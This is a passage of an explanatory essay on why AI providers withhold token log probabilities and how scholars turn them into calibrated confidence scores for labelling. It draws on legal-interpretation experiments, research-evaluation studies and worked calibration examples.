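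Some requests in the thread appeared to succeed but returned no log probabilities, because the user had specified the number of alternatives without also requesting the log probabilities themselves. Before submitting thousands of texts, a researcher should therefore check that the response contains log probabilities and alternatives, and that both labels appear among the alternatives. One successful trial request is enough to check this.

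OpenAI is about to retire the older chat models that supplied log probabilities. Its list of retirements, as of 18 November 2026, gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each, with GPT-6 Luna as the recommended replacement for all four. GPT-5.1 is due to shut down on 1 April 2027, with GPT-6 Sol as its replacement. Both replacements have the "none" setting, so a project can probably keep collecting probabilities, but it will have to test calibration again on the new model.

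OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in an announcement it dates to 14 October 2026. Its policy, on the same page, is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The company says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A research team without that option should finish its labelling, and any comparison between the old and new models, before the shutdown.

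### Copying as a reason to withhold

OpenAI does not explain its restriction in the two model guides or in the changelog entry on GPT-6 Astra. The explanations below are therefore inferences about the company's motives, even where they rest on well-established facts.

The most serious concern is that probabilities help outsiders copy a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that the responses of proprietary services could reveal part of a model's weights. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used such outputs to infer unpublished facts about a model's design. Both papers show that the probabilities contain commercially valuable information, though neither copied a whole model.

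Probabilities can also help a competitor train an imitation of the model. Suppose the model labels an editorial "supports". If the provider also returns probabilities of 0.90 for "supports" and 0.10 for "opposes", the competitor can see how close the decision was and train a new model to reproduce those probabilities. Withholding them makes imitation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, since a competitor can still train on the text of the answers.

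This is a good reason to limit how much information leaves the service, but a weaker reason to refuse a scholar who needs very little of it. If a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens labels 10,000 editorials with one word each, the full set of probabilities contains 2 billion numbers. The probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for each editorial come to 200,000 numbers, and those of the chosen labels alone to 10,000.

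An attacker can get around a cap on the number of alternatives by combining small amounts of information from many specially constructed requests, so the provider would also need to limit the volume of requests or detect suspicious patterns. Ordinary labelling looks very different from such an attack, because the question and permitted answers stay the same and only the text changes.

Rounding is another possible limit, though its form matters, because rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would erase the useful differences close to 1. The provider could instead round the *log odds*, the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability that the model gives some other answer:

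$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Probabilities of 0.990 and 0.9999 then become 4.6 and 9.2, rounded to one decimal place. The rounding removes fine detail but keeps the differences that help a researcher rank doubtful cases.

### Reasoning, misreading and cost

OpenAI's rule fits a second explanation, that the probability of the final answer is less informative after a model has reasoned. That probability reflects only a single run of reasoning, so a user who took it for the model's overall confidence could be badly misled.

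The explanation is plausible, but the rule covers more than log probabilities. OpenAI also prohibits changes to the temperature and a related sampling setting whenever reasoning is on. This suggests that the restriction comes at least partly from how the company runs its reasoning models, rather than from a judgement about confidence scores specifically. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, but the message includes no reason, so both explanations remain possible.

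Even if the concern about what the probabilities mean is right, a provider could address most of it by labelling the figure as the probability of the answer given one run of reasoning. It could return figures only for the visible answer, which would keep the reasoning hidden. Researchers could then test whether the figures were useful for their material. The concern does not apply when a model answers directly, so it cannot justify withholding probabilities for models that have a "none" setting for reasoning.

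Another concern is that users will mistake a high probability for a high chance of being right. In its 2023 guide, OpenAI warns that confidence "measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct", and advises users to test any threshold on their own task. It offers this as advice on using the probabilities, not as a reason to withhold them, and in the same guide recommends accepting headlines above a threshold automatically and sending the less certain ones for manual review.

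Users could misread log probabilities, because chat models can be very overconfident. But only people who have written a program to request the probabilities see them, so a warning in the documentation would reach those users. Without the probabilities, they have to rely on the model's stated confidence, which was a poorer guide in the medical study. Publishing calibration results alongside the probabilities would be a better response to the risk of misreading than withholding them.

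The cost of returning token probabilities is harder to judge from outside. The model already computes them, so returning some doesn't require a second run, but the provider still has to select the alternatives, send them and keep the feature working on every model. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user guesses that OpenAI dropped the feature because the company was running a separate calculation to remove information about tokens it wanted to hide. That is speculation, but the server errors that users reported with later models are consistent with a feature that takes effort to maintain.

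The amount of data depends mainly on the length of the answer. Returning 20 alternatives per token adds 20 entries for a one-token label and 20,000 for a 1,000-token answer. High costs could therefore justify a charge or a limit on long answers, but they are a poor reason to withhold probabilities for one-token labels.

### Probabilities for a fixed set of answers

OpenAI already sells something close to the smallest useful form of access. Its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, became generally available on 22 October 2026 after a public test starting on 6 October. The user supplies a text or image and questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and the service returns a structured result with no prose.

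Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) describes three types of question for OpenAI's Decisions API. A "predicate" returns the probability that a statement is true, such as 0.9 that a product is visibly damaged. A "choice" selects one option from a list. A "score" places the material on an ordered scale. In an example from TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of being charged twice, and the service assigns the message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a separate confidence figure of 0.93. The user's program can then send messages below a chosen threshold to a person.

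For the editorials, a researcher could ask a predicate question ("Does this editorial support the bill?") or offer a choice between "supports" and "does not support". The scale is less suitable for finding doubtful cases, because its result is an average weighted by the probability of each level. On a scale from 1 to 3, the result is 2 both when the model is certain of level 2 and when it is evenly split between levels 1 and 3.

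The price makes this practical for scholarship. According to Mynavi News, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output. If the 10,000 editorials averaged 1,000 tokens each, labelling them all would cost about $1, plus a little for the questions. Evidently, a company can return probabilities for a fixed set of answers at low cost when it designs a service to do so. TuttoTech lists similar products from TypeSafe AI, Perplexity and Cloudflare.

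These figures need the same checks as any other confidence score. Neither news report explains how the confidence figure differs from the probability, or gives any measurement of calibration. The figures in their examples have one or two decimal places, so researchers should check whether actual responses distinguish 0.990 from 0.9999. TuttoTech also reports OpenAI's advice to include a fallback option such as "other". That seems sensible for customer messages, but a similar option lowered accuracy and calibration in tests by Kadavath and colleagues.

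The service also covers only GPT-6 Luna. A probability from Luna does not measure the confidence of GPT-6 Astra, and a researcher who chose Astra for its ability to interpret difficult texts would still have no token probabilities for its answers.

### Access for approved researchers

A provider that does not want to release probabilities to everyone could give them to approved researchers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed research interfaces that would give outside researchers deeper access than ordinary customers have, while the developer kept control of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that outsiders cannot examine a system thoroughly if they can only send it questions and read the replies. Both papers call for much more than token probabilities,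 which would be among the easiest things to supply.

OpenAI already requires approval for more sensitive products. It restricts GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved organisations, and has separate levels of approval for its cybersecurity models. It could use a similar scheme to offer log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, with limits on volume and a ban on using them to train competing models. This would address the fear of copying more directly than a general refusal does, because OpenAI would know who was requesting the data and why.

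Finlayson and colleagues suggest that wider access could also make providers more accountable, because the information that exposes a model's design can help users detect when a provider has changed the model without changing its name. If a provider chose which researchers received probabilities, it would also control who could run these checks, and it might be slow to approve its critics. Having an independent body approve researchers, such as a university consortium or a public research body, would reduce that problem but take longer to set up.

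Approval also takes time and favours people at established institutions. A doctoral student who wants to label a few thousand editorials should not need a security review to get one number per text. For that kind of work, it seems better to give all users access to the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, and to require approval only for researchers who need long lists of alternatives, very large numbers of requests or probabilities from the models' reasoning.

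## What scholars cannot know when a model's confidence is not reported

Without token probabilities, a scholar sees which answer the model gave but not how close the decision was. A model that always writes its more probable label will write "supports" whether that label's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. The scholar therefore can't pick out the labels most likely to be wrong, and may not notice if the errors fall mainly in one group of texts. Some of the best-documented examples come from legal interpretation, because judges and legal scholars have put disputed phrases to chatbots and critics have repeated their experiments.

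### How a bare label misleads

Suppose a model labels 10,000 newspaper editorials by whether they support a bill, and a scholar reports that a majority do because 5,400 are labeled "supports". Suppose the model gave 1,000 of those 5,400 labels a probability of only 0.55, that this figure was well calibrated, and that all the other labels were right. About 450 of the 1,000 are then wrong, and the number of supporting editorials is about 4,950, slightly under half. The scholar cannot tell from the labels alone that the reported majority depends on editorials the model found nearly as likely not to support the bill.

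Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and the scholar has time to reread 1,000 editorials. A random selection will contain about 100 of the errors. If the model's probabilities rank answers reasonably well, the 1,000 least confident labels might contain 400. Without the probabilities, the scholar would do the same amount of reading but leave 300 more errors in the data.

Errors concentrated in one group do more damage because they can produce a false finding. Suppose 8,000 editorials come from national papers and 2,000 from regional ones, and half of each group supports the bill. The model mislabels 400 national editorials, equally in both directions, so measured national support is still 50%. It also mislabels 600 regional editorials, all of them ironic pieces against the bill that it labels as support. Overall accuracy is 90%, but measured support in the regional papers is 80%, so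 the scholar will report a regional difference of 30 percentage points that does not exist. Lower probabilities on the regional labels would have given the scholar a reason to check them, unless the model assigned equally high probabilities to its labels for ironic pieces.

### Inductive risk

The scholar here is deciding without the necessary information, and so faces what philosophers of science call *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

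In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including how scientists classify their evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which tissue slides from rats exposed to dioxin showed tumours. Classifying those slides is the same kind of task as labelling borderline editorials.

The dependence on cost can be written down. Let $p$ be the chance that an editorial supports the bill, $a$ the cost of wrongly labelling it "supports", and $b$ the cost of missing a real supporter. The label "supports" has the lower expected cost when

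$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the scholar is publishing a list of newspapers that backed the bill, naming one wrongly might be four times as bad as leaving one out, so the label should require a probability above 0.8. A probability above 0.2 is enough if the scholar is gathering candidates to read later, when missing a newspaper might be four times as bad as including one wrongly. A model that returns only its more probable label applies a threshold of 0.5 in both cases, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

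Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956, in reply to Rudner, that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will bear the consequences. A labelling service could do the same by reporting a probability with each label. If it returns only labels, a scholar can still use their average accuracy to weigh the consequences of error for the whole collection, but not for a single editorial.

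### Chatbots and the ordinary meaning of words

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand the words of a statute or contract. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the parties disputed whether a landscaper's insurance covered work on an in-ground trampoline. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing such a trampoline counted. ChatGPT said yes and gave reasons. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) put the same two questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer, also with reasons.

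They traced the reversal to small, random differences in how the model worded its definition. When the list of examples in the definition ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no in the next answer rose by 71.4%. When the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio fell by 29.8%. Someone who reads only one transcript sees a fluent explanation and cannot tell that a synonym might have reversed the answer.

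Judge Newsom was more careful in a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, which turned to the phrase "physically restrained". He asked three chatbots ten times each, and the answers agreed that restraint requires bodily contact or a device. Repetition is sensible, but ten answers per chatbot are too few to measure confidence well. A model that gives one answer with a probability of 0.8 will give it all ten times in about one experiment in nine. Readers also have to decide how much variation matters. According to *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025), Newsom took the small differences between answers as a sign of agreement on a common core, while the legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert found substantial variation in ChatGPT's answers and questioned whether anyone could replicate them.

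*Generative Interpretation* (2024), by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, makes the fullest case for using language models in this way. It compares the models with the flawed tools that courts use now. Judges can choose the dictionary that suits them, and surveys are too slow and expensive for most disputes. A model is cheap and quick, and it can process a phrase together with the rest of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman also advise judges to check one model against another, and they leave judges to decide how close two meanings must be. Grimmelmann and colleagues regard them as by far the most careful of the advocates, and reran one of their experiments from the published code in a few hours for about $50.

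In *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date a spouse filed for divorce, but the wife had filed twice, years apart. Arbel and Hoffman asked OpenAI's davinci-003 which filing counted, and it gave "second" a probability of 94.72%. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the question to its recommended successor, "first" was more than twice as probable as "second".

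Even within GPT-3.5, the result depended on the sentence the model was writing. "First" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When the question was multiple choice, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91%, whichever date was listed there. GPT-4 Turbo seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but the names affected its answer. The probability that it immediately chose the second filing was 18.3% when Jennie was filing and Mark was paying, and 49% when the names were swapped.

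These results count against reading 94.72% as the chance that "second" is the right interpretation, or as the share of English speakers who would agree. The critics could still see from the probabilities that changing two names more than doubled the probability of an answer without making that answer certain. If each model had returned only a word, they could have seen some of the answers flip, but they would have needed many repeated requests to detect that change in probability.

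### Eight cases in the Ninth Circuit

Scher tested a model against real court rulings on whether a legal text is ambiguous. He searched the opinions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued between January 2023 and January 2025. He kept eight cases in which the interpretation decided the outcome, the court ruled explicitly on ambiguity, and the disputed text was short enough to give to the model. He then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 100 paraphrases of a yes-or-no question about each case.

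GPT-4 Turbo answered every paraphrase with a number from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Scher recorded the five most probable numbers, multiplied each by its probability and added the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} v_k\,p_k$$

If the model gives 100 a probability of 0.6, 50 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.1, the score is the weighted average, 75. The method, adapted from work by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, combines stated confidence with token probability. Scores near 0 or 100 suggest a clear text, and scores in between suggest an ambiguous one.

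| Case and disputed question | Average score | Court majority | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero*: is a security queue "authorized attendance" at work? | 66.07 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| *Gonzales*: does "function or duty" cover only duties that cannot be delegated? | Nearly all 100 | Clear | Clear |
| *Leuthauser*: are airport screeners "law enforcement officers"? | 31.71 | Clear | Ambiguous |
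| *M&T Farms*: is selling partners' crops "farming activity"? | 98.47 | Ambiguous | Clear |
| *Toledo*: does "charged with" include informal charges? | 43.12 | Clear | Ambiguous |
| *Paulson*: does a date apply to both verbs in a tax law? | Overwhelmingly "yes" | Clear | Clear |
| *Scheu*: was dragging a victim into a cornfield abduction? | 99.46 | Clear | Clear |
| *Trumbull*: does a 17-round pistol take a "large capacity magazine"? | 100 | Ambiguous | Clear |

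The model's results on ambiguity differed from the court majority's view in four of the eight cases. (One passage in the article gives five matches, but its table and discussion give four.) A match on ambiguity did not always mean the same reading of the text. In *Paulson*, the court found the text clear and the model's confidence was also high, but in the reading that the court rejected.

The distribution of the scores is more informative than the averages. In *Buero*, *Leuthauser* and *Toledo*, the scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so one paraphrase produced a confident yes and another a confident no. A judge who asked one version of the *Buero* question might have seen the same firm "yes" as in *Scheu*, where 98 of 100 paraphrases scored near 100. Even the probability for that one wording would not have separated the two cases, but comparing scores across many wordings did.

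Eight cases are too few to estimate how often the model departs from the courts. If the eight were a random sample, four departures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The comparison is also uneven because courts apply legal rules that have little to do with ordinary usage, such as deference to an agency's interpretation, which mattered in *M&T Farms* and *Trumbull*. For *Trumbull*, the model had to apply the phrase to one pistol, and a person could be certain that 17 rounds is "large" while still thinking the word vague. Some scores are also hard to interpret because a weighted average near 50 can hide a split between 0 and 100. The study is better evidence that identical-looking answers can differ greatly in stability than that the model is wrong half the time.

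### Answers that change with the wording

Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested about 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions taken from Arbel and Hoffman. Scher reports that GPT-4o was sometimes completely confident in one answer and, after a slight rewording, equally confident in the opposite one. Choi also asked eight models and 1,007 people the same questions about ordinary meaning. Agreement was 0.051 among the models, close to none, and 0.285 among the people. The people evidently disagreed a good deal too, so part of the difficulty lies in the questions.

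Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 invented insurance disputes about which earlier researchers had surveyed more than 1,300 people. They gave each dispute to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, and phrased the question in nine ways. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement under all nine phrasings.

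The models would do better in ordinary use than that figure suggests. One phrasing asks whether the reader disagrees with the statement that someone is *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same judgement under at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 disputes. On the plainest phrasing, the difference between its token probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the person was covered. With a cut-off set from the human answers, that difference predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". But in one dispute about water damage, GPT-4's probabilities favoured "covered" by 0.85 when only 17% of people agreed. Purushothama and colleagues decline to treat the probabilities as confidence, and conclude that an error rate of one in six is too high for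 a tool of legal interpretation.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring, which included reading answers off the probabilities and rejecting correct answers that used unexpected words. This is a valid concern for anyone who takes probabilities from free text, but less so for the legal studies, where the answers that flipped were "yes" and "no", or opposite ends of a numerical scale. A scholar with access to the probabilities can also see when unexpected words are getting much of the probability, and change the prompt.

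### Research evaluation, where the probabilities helped

The clearest benefit of token probabilities so far is in grading research quality. In the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic assessment, panels of British academics grade research from one star (nationally relevant) to four (world-leading). Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 96,800 articles submitted to the 2021 assessment and asked for a grade. They recorded the probability of each alternative grade and used these to calculate a weighted average, so a probability of 0.82 for "3" and 0.18 for "4" gives a score of 3.18.

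The model graded one article five times and wrote "3" every time. The scores weighted by token probability ranged from 3.08 to 3.18, slightly towards a 4, but a scholar who saw only the grades could not have known this. Such differences make it possible to rank thousands of articles that have the same grade.

The assessment's organisers destroyed the grades of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the scores with the average grade of each article's department. Weighting by probability gave slightly higher correlations than their earlier method, in which the model could discuss an article before grading it. It was the best method they tried in 24 of 34 fields, which together contain 98% of the articles. The plain grades from the same short prompt did worse than the earlier method, so the gain came from the probabilities, not the change of prompt.

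Asking the model to write out a percentage for each grade did much worse, and the percentages were a poor guide even to the model's own grading. In medicine and the life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. For articles with that list, the model's other replies put more than 90% in the three-star category, compared with 40% in the list.

The improvement was small, and a departmental average is only a rough measure of one article's quality. The study also tested only ranking, because the model's grades cluster around three stars and are not on the panels' scale. The weighted scores were the best method in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. Still, the model produced the extra information for every article, and a service that returned only the grade would have discarded it.

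### Closed models in research

Alexis Palmer, Noah Smith and Arthur Spirling argue in *Using Proprietary Language Models in Academic Research Requires Explicit Justification* (2024) that scholars who choose a closed model should justify that choice to their readers. A common worry about such models is that nobody can repeat the work later. *Famiglio* is an example, because the model that produced the 94.72% figure is no longer available. Unreported confidence is a separate problem because it affects the original scholar during the analysis, even if the provider never withdraws the model.

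An open-weight model solves both problems, but it may make more mistakes. Suppose one labels 88% of the 10,000 editorials correctly, and the scholar rereads the 1,000 least confident labels and finds 450 of the 1,200 errors, leaving 750. A closed model without probabilities that is 92% accurate makes 800 errors, and rereading 1,000 labels at random finds about 80, leaving 720. At 91% accuracy, the closed model would leave 810. Because a difference of one percentage point can change which model leaves fewer errors, a scholar should test both on the same hand-coded sample before choosing. The comparison also gives readers the kind of concrete justification that Palmer and colleagues ask for.

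### Objections

A misleading probability is worse than none for a judge who asks one question and has no other cases to check it against. Chat models are usually overconfident, and a figure such as 94.72% looks scientific. In *M&T Farms* and *Trumbull*, scores near 100 would have reassured a judge about phrases that the court found ambiguous. But a scholar with 10,000 editorials and 500 hand-coded ones can use the hand-coded sample to measure how accurate the probabilities are, and often to correct them. Withholding the probabilities doesn't prevent false assurance either. Both ChatGPT answers about the trampoline came without one and were written as though the matter were settled.

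Another objection is that hand-coding makes probabilities unnecessary. If 50 of the 500 sampled labels are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, and the scholar can be fairly sure it lies between 7.5% and 13%. This may be enough for a claim about the whole collection, since scholars can correct the total for the model's errors. The sample would also reveal that the regional difference described earlier is false, because about 100 of the sampled editorials would be regional and about 30 of those would be mislabelled.

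The sample is much less informative about small groups. A newspaper with 200 editorials would contribute about ten to it, and three errors among ten are compatible with an error rate from 7% to 65%. The scholar also cannot use the sample to tell which labels are doubtful among the 9,500 editorials nobody has read, except by comparing error rates between groups she thought to check. A court interpreting one phrase in one contract has no such sample.

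Scholars have relied for decades on human coders who don't report their confidence, so a label can be useful without a probability. But projects with human coders have other ways to find doubtful cases. Two people can code the same text, and their disagreements show where it is hard. A coder can write "unsure" in the margin or explain a choice when asked. Judges also publish their disagreements, and in three of Scher's eight cases a separate opinion showed that a member of the panel disagreed about ambiguity. Running the same model twice is a poor replacement for a second coder, because both runs are prone to the same errors. Asking people to rate their confidence in 10,000 labels would also add a great deal of work, whereas a model already computes a probability for each label as it produces it.

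## Turning token probabilities into a confidence score for each answer

A scholar needs one number for each label, but a service that supplies token probabilities returns a list of tokens and log probabilities for each position in the reply. Although the conversion takes only a few lines of code for one-word labels, it involves several choices, some of which can make the same model look well or badly calibrated.

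### The steps for a one-word label

The scholar first asks a question with a short, closed list of answers. For the 10,000 editorials, the prompt might end with "Does this editorial support the bill? Answer only Yes or No." Each label should be a single token if possible. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that services return probabilities only along the text the model wrote. If the labels include "strongly supports" and "mildly supports" and the reply begins with "strongly", the service doesn't return the probabilities of what would have followed "mildly", so the scholar can't calculate the total probability of support.

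The request should turn on log probabilities and, in a separate setting, set the number of alternative tokens to the maximum the service allows. The program then has to find the token that contains the answer. This is normally the first token, but a reply can also begin with a quotation mark, a line break or a bracket, so searching for the label is safer than assuming its position.

Suppose the service returns these probabilities at that position for one editorial:

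| Token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.62 | yes |
| " yes" (with a leading space) | 0.10 | yes |
| "No" | 0.20 | no |
| " no" (with a leading space) | 0.03 | no |
| All other tokens | 0.05 | neither |

The model can write the same label with or without a capital letter or a leading space, and each version is a separate token. Adding the probabilities of each label's versions gives 0.72 for yes and 0.23 for no. The probability of a word fragment can also count toward a label. In OpenAI's headline example, the second most probable token after "Politics" was "Polit", the beginning of the same word.

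Adding up the probabilities of each label's spellings can change the label as well as the score. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.40, "No" 0.35 and " no" 0.20, a model that always writes its most probable token would write "Yes", although the two spellings of "no" total 0.55. The scholar should therefore take the label with the highest total.

An exact list of accepted spellings is better than a loose rule. Gulati and Wunder (2026) found in *Auditing the Judge* that a rule accepting any token beginning with "no" matched 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary, including " not" and " November". The loose rule barely changed the ranking of answers in their tests, but an exact list takes no more work.

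The last calculation is to *renormalise*, which means dividing each label's total by the sum for all the permitted labels:

$$c(\ell) = \frac{\sum_{t \in V_\ell} p(t)}{\sum_{m \in L}\,\sum_{t \in V_m} p(t)}$$

Here $L$ is the set of labels, $V_\ell$ is the set of tokens that spell label $\ell$, and $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$. For the editorial, the score for "yes" is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.23), or 0.758. This is the probability of "yes" given that the model answers with one of the two labels.

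Renormalising matters because a raw probability can be low for reasons other than uncertainty about the answer. A model may give "yes" a much higher probability than "no" but still be quite likely to begin with some other word. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared raw and renormalised probabilities for five open-weight models on five sets of questions, each in five phrasings. The calibration errors of the two scores differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, a Mistral model classifying sentiment had a calibration error of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalising.

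Renormalising can also hide a high probability of answers outside the labels. If "yes" had a probability of 0.03, "no" 0.01 and other tokens 0.96, the score for yes would be 0.75, almost the same as in the worked example, although the model would nearly always have produced something else, perhaps "Partly" or "Mixed". The scholar should record the probability outside the labels in its own column and read the editorials where it is large.

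It is worth storing the whole list of alternatives, the full reply, the exact prompt, the model version and the date. A scholar who keeps only the final score can't later add a missed spelling or compare raw and renormalised scores. The log probabilities should stay unrounded. In Gulati and Wunder's six tests, between 68% and 96% of scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so most of the ranking depended on small differences between these scores.

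### Answers of several tokens

Some labels take more than one token, so the scholar has to combine several probabilities. The table compares three methods on two answers. The first answer is a two-token label with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. The second is a ten-token sentence, "The editorial as a whole supports the proposed bill," in which "supports" has a probability of 0.50 and each of the other nine tokens has a probability of 0.999.

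| Method | Two-token label | Ten-token sentence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.855 | 0.496 | The chance that the model writes exactly this text |
| Geometric mean | 0.925 | 0.932 | The typical probability per token |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.50 | The least certain token |

Of the three scores, only the product is the probability of the whole answer, but it falls as the answer gets longer, even if the extra words don't change the meaning. Taking the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product for $n$ tokens) removes the effect of length. But it also averages the one word that matters with the rest, so the sentence scores higher than the label even though the model is evenly split on whether the editorial supports the bill. The minimum is the probability of that word here, but in other sentences it could be the probability of an unusual adjective or a name with several spellings.

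The choice of method has a large effect on calibration. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) compares these three methods with the arithmetic mean and the first token's probability, and reports that the choice among the five changed a model's calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, which appears to be the research paper behind that post, gives the same range. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found a smaller effect, about 0.06, but compared only the geometric mean and the first token.

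For a label from a fixed list, the most defensible score is the probability of the token that distinguishes the labels, or the product of the probabilities if two tokens matter. Free text may have no such token, so the average log probability of the whole answer is a reasonable start. In Nguyen's *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), this average had an AUROC between 0.717 and 0.833 for three small open-weight models on short trivia answers. On harder ten-option questions, the AUROC was between 0.650 and 0.714, which makes the average modestly useful for finding errors.

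### Top probability, margin and entropy

Once the scholar has a probability for every label, there are three common ways to summarise them. The *top probability* is that of the most probable label. The *margin* is the difference between the top probability and the next one. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over all the labels:

$$H = -\sum_{\ell \in L} c(\ell)\ln c(\ell)$$

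For the worked example, the top probability is 0.758, the margin is 0.758 - 0.242 = 0.516, and the entropy is 0.55, compared with a maximum of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) for two labels. With only two labels, each of these summaries can be calculated from the others, and all three rank the editorials in the same order of doubt.

With three or more labels, the rankings can differ. Suppose the scholar adds "neutral" as a label:

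| Editorial | Supports | Opposes | Neutral | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Editorial A is the most doubtful by margin, because the model gives support and opposition almost equal probability, but the least doubtful by entropy, because the model gives one label almost no probability. If the probabilities were well calibrated, A and B would each have a 50% chance of being wrong, so the top probability is the best score for a scholar who only wants to find errors. The margin is more useful when confusing support with opposition would be the worst mistake, and entropy is more useful for finding texts that fit none of the categories well.

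Entropy should be calculated over labels, not tokens. In the worked example, the entropy over the five rows of tokens is 1.10, twice the entropy over the labels, mostly because different spellings of the same answer count as disagreement.

In *LLM Chain Ensembles for Scalable and Accurate Data Annotation*, Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues (2024) used a margin between log probabilities to label texts by stance, ideology and misinformation. Each model kept the labels with the largest margins and passed the remaining texts to another model. For the worked example, the margin is $\ln(0.72/0.23)$, or 1.14. The probabilities don't need renormalising, because the divisor cancels out, and differences between probabilities near 1 remain visible. Like entropy, the margin is only a ranking score until the scholar has compared it with hand-coded labels.

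### When the model reasons before it answers

One problem with having a model write out its reasoning before the label is that the label no longer comes at the start of the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to think step by step about school science questions, and scored the replies with a program that looked for the answer at the beginning. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 0.796 to 0.142 because the replies began with words such as "The" or "First". When the researchers added "Final answer:" to the same replies and had the models supply one letter, accuracy was 0.808.

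The right token's probability still applies only to the reasoning in a single run. As in the earlier example, one request can return 0.99 for a label that the model reaches in only seven runs out of ten.

A prompt that asks for an explanation before the label can make the label's token probability less informative, even if the provider returns probabilities only with reasoning switched off. In the results table of *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), the AUROC of the token probability for small models answering trivia questions was 0.729 with a plain prompt and 0.593 with a step-by-step prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered the AUROC, to 0.563.

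Asking for the label first and the explanation second avoids both problems. The model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't affect the probability of a label that comes before it. If the labels are much less accurate without reasoning, the scholar can let the model reason first and average each label's probability over several runs. But when the probabilities in each run are near 0 or 1, that average is almost the same as the share of runs that give the label, which the scholar can count without token probabilities.

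### How much the prompt matters

Kim and Kang measured how far the text before an answer affects its token probability. They had five open-weight models answer questions from four sets and state a confidence for each answer. They then scored the same answers in different contexts, taking the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the original prompt, which asked for a "best guess" and a probability.

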